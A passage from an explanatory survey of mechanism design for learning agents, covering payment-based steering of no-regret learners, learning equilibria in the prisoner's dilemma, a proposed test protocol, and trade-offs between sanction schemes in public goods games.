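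They first tested the method on 12 two-player games with two actions each, including the prisoner's dilemma. The mechanism in these games was one of the players, and its strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over the other player's 50 learning steps, the mechanism matched the best standard strategy in 11 games and clearly beat it in the prisoner's dilemma. The mechanism was maximising its own return, so these results show that one player can shape another's learning, but not whether social welfare rises.

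In the resource-allocation game, the mechanism's return does measure welfare, because it is the participants' average earnings over ten learning steps. Four participants with unequal endowments each choose what fraction of their endowment to put into a pool, which grows by 60%. The mechanism then divides the pool among them. The comparison rules divide it equally, at random, in proportion to the amount each participant gave, or in proportion to the fraction they gave.

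To test the rules with people, Balaguer and colleagues recruited 236 groups of four online. Each group played one game with equal shares and then played under two of the rules, in varying order. The trained rule kept the lead it had shown in simulation, but many people dropped out, and software made random contributions in their place. These made up 39% of all responses, so one or two members of a typical group were contributing at random. The analysis excluded these responses, but they still affected what the remaining players earned and may have affected what they did next. The comparison would also be biased if people were more likely to leave under some rules than others.

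*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reduced trial and error by learning a simulator from recorded behaviour. The simulator infers agents' hidden traits, such as skill, and uses them to predict how the agents will respond to a mechanism. In a tax game, four simulated workers kept learning while the designer reset tax rates every 100 steps without seeing their skills. The method matched a standard reinforcement learner on productivity and achieved more equality. The comparison uses scores taken after 1,000 steps, so it doesn't measure how much welfare the workers lost before then. The mathematical justification also assumes that each agent's behaviour is fixed by its traits and the current situation, which isn't true of workers who are still learning.

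### Payments that fade as agents learn

A designer can also pay agents to behave well early on, then pay less as they learn. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, worked out how small the payments can be when agents are no-regret learners and the target is already an equilibrium. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A player who plays their part in the target receives

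α if everyone else does too, or 1 + α if anyone else does not.

A player who does anything else receives nothing. The larger payment covers the most that a player could lose by sticking to the target when others don't, so the target action is always better by at least α. Each deviation therefore adds at least α to a player's regret, and a player whose total regret is R can deviate at most R/α times. With n players, the average payment to each of them over T rounds is at most

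α + nR/(αT).

A small α keeps payments low once everyone complies, but it gives learners little reason to change, so the period of large payments lasts longer. The bound is lowest when α = √(nR/T). If regret grows with √T, the average payment then shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4). Playing 100 times as many rounds cuts the average payment to about a third but raises the total about 32-fold. Zhang, Farina and colleagues also proved that no fixed total budget is enough, because low-regret learners can keep returning to a bad equilibrium until the money runs out.

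Payments can fade only if the target is an equilibrium without them. Full contribution in the four-player public goods game is not, so the designer would have to pay each player about 12 tokens in every round, indefinitely. That is 48 tokens for the group, exactly what full contribution adds to its welfare. The net gain would therefore be zero if the payments were counted as a cost, and 48 tokens a round if they were counted as transfers. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows for permanent payments by having the designer maximise the benefit minus the amount paid. The designer doesn't know at first what the agents want, and learns this by varying the payments and observing how the agents respond. Halving the error in these estimates takes about four times as many rounds.

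Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, combined learning about the agents with steering them. In their stag hunt, two players earned 1 each if both hunted stag and 0.6 each if both hunted hare. If only one hunted stag, that player earned 0 and the other earned 0.7. The players soon followed the designer's recommendations, which ended the large compensation payments, but the recommendations started out almost random and improved slowly. Following random recommendations earns each player 0.575 on average, slightly less than if both always hunted hare. Two players who each already hunted stag 90% of the time would earn about 0.88 each, so steering would at first lower their earnings.

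The published curves leave out the rounds that the designer uses to learn the players' preferences. Under the algorithm's schedule, those rounds make up a tenth of the first 10,000. The guaranteed bound on average payments is also weak. It shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

### Choosing a learning algorithm as a strategy

Steering takes the agents' learning algorithms as given, but the agents' owners can often choose those algorithms. In a learning game, each owner picks an algorithm and receives whatever it earns against the others. The algorithms form a learning equilibrium if no owner would earn more by switching alone. Early losses affect the equilibrium if earnings cover a limited period or later rounds are discounted, but not if earnings are long-run averages, as in the formal definition that Clifton and Riché use. *Foolproof Cooperative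 Learning* (Perolat, Geist and Pietquin, 2020) also defines the equilibrium by asymptotic scores.

Clifton and Riché did compare algorithms over a limited period, 4,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid each player −1 a round and mutual defection −2. Their algorithm, the learning tit-for-tat described earlier, punished suspected defection for one episode of 20 rounds. It announces the punishment so that a counterpart using the same algorithm doesn't treat it as a defection and retaliate. The table compares a tolerant version, which needs strong evidence before it punishes, with a strict one. The exploiter assumes that it faces the tolerant version and defects whenever it expects to go unpunished.

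| First algorithm | Second algorithm | First earns per round | Second earns per round | Joint loss over 4,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | Tolerant | −1.11 | −1.11 | 880 |
| Strict | Strict | −1.28 | −1.20 | 1,920 |
| Tolerant | Exploiter | −1.41 | −0.98 | 1,560 |
| Strict | Exploiter | −0.91 | −1.81 | 2,880 |

The last column measures the shortfall from full cooperation. All four pairs eventually settled on cooperation, so their long-run averages are the same and the differences in shortfall come entirely from the learning period. Two strict algorithms lost more than twice as much as two tolerant ones, probably because of false alarms. But strictness made exploitation unprofitable, whereas the exploiter earned more than an honest algorithm against the tolerant version.

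At the equilibrium of this limited game, the first owner picks the tolerant version 88% of the time and the strict one otherwise. The second owner picks the strict version 88% of the time and the exploiter otherwise. Together they lose about 1,240 points over the 4,000 rounds. The averages have standard errors of up to 0.1 points per round, or 400 points per player over the game, so the exact mix is uncertain.

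### A test protocol

Experimenters testing the whole path should record net welfare in every round and list payments separately, so that readers can count them as costs or as transfers. Zhang, Farina and colleagues plot payments alongside welfare. Experimenters should also report welfare per round once behaviour has settled, or say that it hasn't, and total welfare at several horizons. Fixing the horizons in advance prevents them from choosing one that favours a particular mechanism.

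The starting point can matter as much as the rules. The table below applies the break-even comparison to schemes A and B from the earlier example. Scheme A destroys the free-rider's 15 tokens, while B gives them to the other players. As before, free-riding falls by 10% a round.

| Test condition | Rounds before A's total catches up with B's |
|---|---|
| One of the four players free-rides at first | 23 |
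| Two free-ride at first | 50 |
| All four free-ride at first | 100 |
| Two free-ride at first, and a shock restarts learning every 40 rounds | Never |

The experimenter can create a shock by changing the players' costs partway through a run, and can test turnover by replacing experienced agents with new ones. If the mechanisms rank differently in these runs than in undisturbed ones, the designer needs to estimate how often such changes will happen in use.

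The protocol should also include earnings for each type of participant. Suppose contributors pay for the sanctions in scheme A. In a first round with two contributors and two free-riders, each contributor earns 11 tokens and each free-rider earns 21, even after sanctions. Under scheme B, all four earn 24. Contributors therefore bear most of A's early loss and may leave before the scheme has had time to work.

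The same figures show why a test should include several learning rules. Under either scheme, a free-rider in this group who works out the payoff from contributing finds that they would have earned more. A player who copies the group's highest earner would learn to free-ride under A and have no reason to change under B, so the 10% decline assumed in the table would be wrong for both schemes.

### Ways to cut early losses

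A designer can run the worst rounds in a simulator, so that real participants don't bear those losses. The rule for the resource-allocation game went through 5,000 adjustments of ten learning steps each, or 50,000 rounds of play, before it was tested on people. Agents can also be trained in advance. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) trained both cooperative and punishing behaviour before deployment, so their agents didn't have to learn how to punish while real payoffs were at stake. But some of the losses will still occur after deployment if real learners respond differently from simulated ones.

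If a player's first offence brings only a warning, the group loses only the missing contribution, worth 12 tokens. The illustrative player who needed 16 sanctions under scheme A would have lost the group 512 tokens while learning. The group avoids that loss if such a player believes the warning, so warning is worthwhile even if only one in 40 of these players believes it. But a warning also leaves the first offence unpunished, and anyone who can return under a new name can keep committing first offences. Announcing the rule before play starts avoids this problem, though agents that learn only from payoffs will ignore the announcement.

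Graduated sanctions start mild and become harsher with each offence. They can backfire with slow learners. Suppose the same player receives two deduction points instead of five for each of the first five offences. Two points take 6 tokens, less than the 12-token gain from free-riding, so the player still profits from these offences. The player then needs 14 full sanctions to learn. The total is still 80 points, but three extra rounds of free-riding cost the group another 36 tokens. Graduated sanctions are more useful when the offender knows the rule and has slipped, or when the accusation is wrong. With them, a mistaken first sanction costs the group 8 tokens instead of 20.

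Redistributing fines removes most of the direct loss, but it can weaken the deterrent. If a 15-token fine goes into a fund that all four players share equally, the offender gets 3.75 tokens back and loses only 11.25, less than the gain from free-riding. The fine would have to exceed 16 tokens to deter. Excluding the offender from the fund, as scheme B does, restores the full penalty but strengthens the motive for false accusations.

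### The risk of overfitting

A mechanism tuned to the learning period may work well only for the learners used to tune it. It may also produce good early rounds but a worse equilibrium. Overfitting is a risk in *The Good Shepherd* because every simulated participant followed the same learning rule. The test with people is some evidence that the result carries over, despite the dropouts. A more direct check is to tune the mechanism on some learning rules and test it on others, keeping it only if it still outperforms the alternatives. Equilibrium analysis is also accurate only for some agents, those that have finished learning and reached the equilibrium it assumes.

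Some mechanisms work for a whole class of learners. Steering with payments assumes only that the agents have low regret, and *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) develops methods for designers who are unsure how the agents learn. *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2018) designs taxes that lead to an efficient equilibrium whether agents respond to the last round, an average of recent rounds or the whole history.

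We can learn very little about early welfare from some of these guarantees. With the settings for one of Sinha and Anastasopoulos's simulated networks, the proof guarantees only that the distance to equilibrium shrinks by at least about 0.02% a round. At that rate, halving the distance would take about 3,800 rounds, although actual convergence may be much faster. The taxes also balance only at equilibrium, and Sinha and Anastasopoulos suggest adjusting them to balance during learning too.

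A designer can protect the long-run outcome by setting a minimum for equilibrium welfare and comparing early losses only among mechanisms that meet it. The designer can also change the rules over time. Schemes A and B impose the same penalty on a free-rider, so a designer could run B for the first 16 rounds, while free-riding is common, and then switch to A. If free-riding keeps falling by 10% a round, the group ends up with A's higher equilibrium welfare and stays 198 tokens ahead of a group that used A from the start. But the switch might prompt players to test the new rule. Each extra act of free-riding under A costs the group 32 tokens, so seven of them would cancel the gain.
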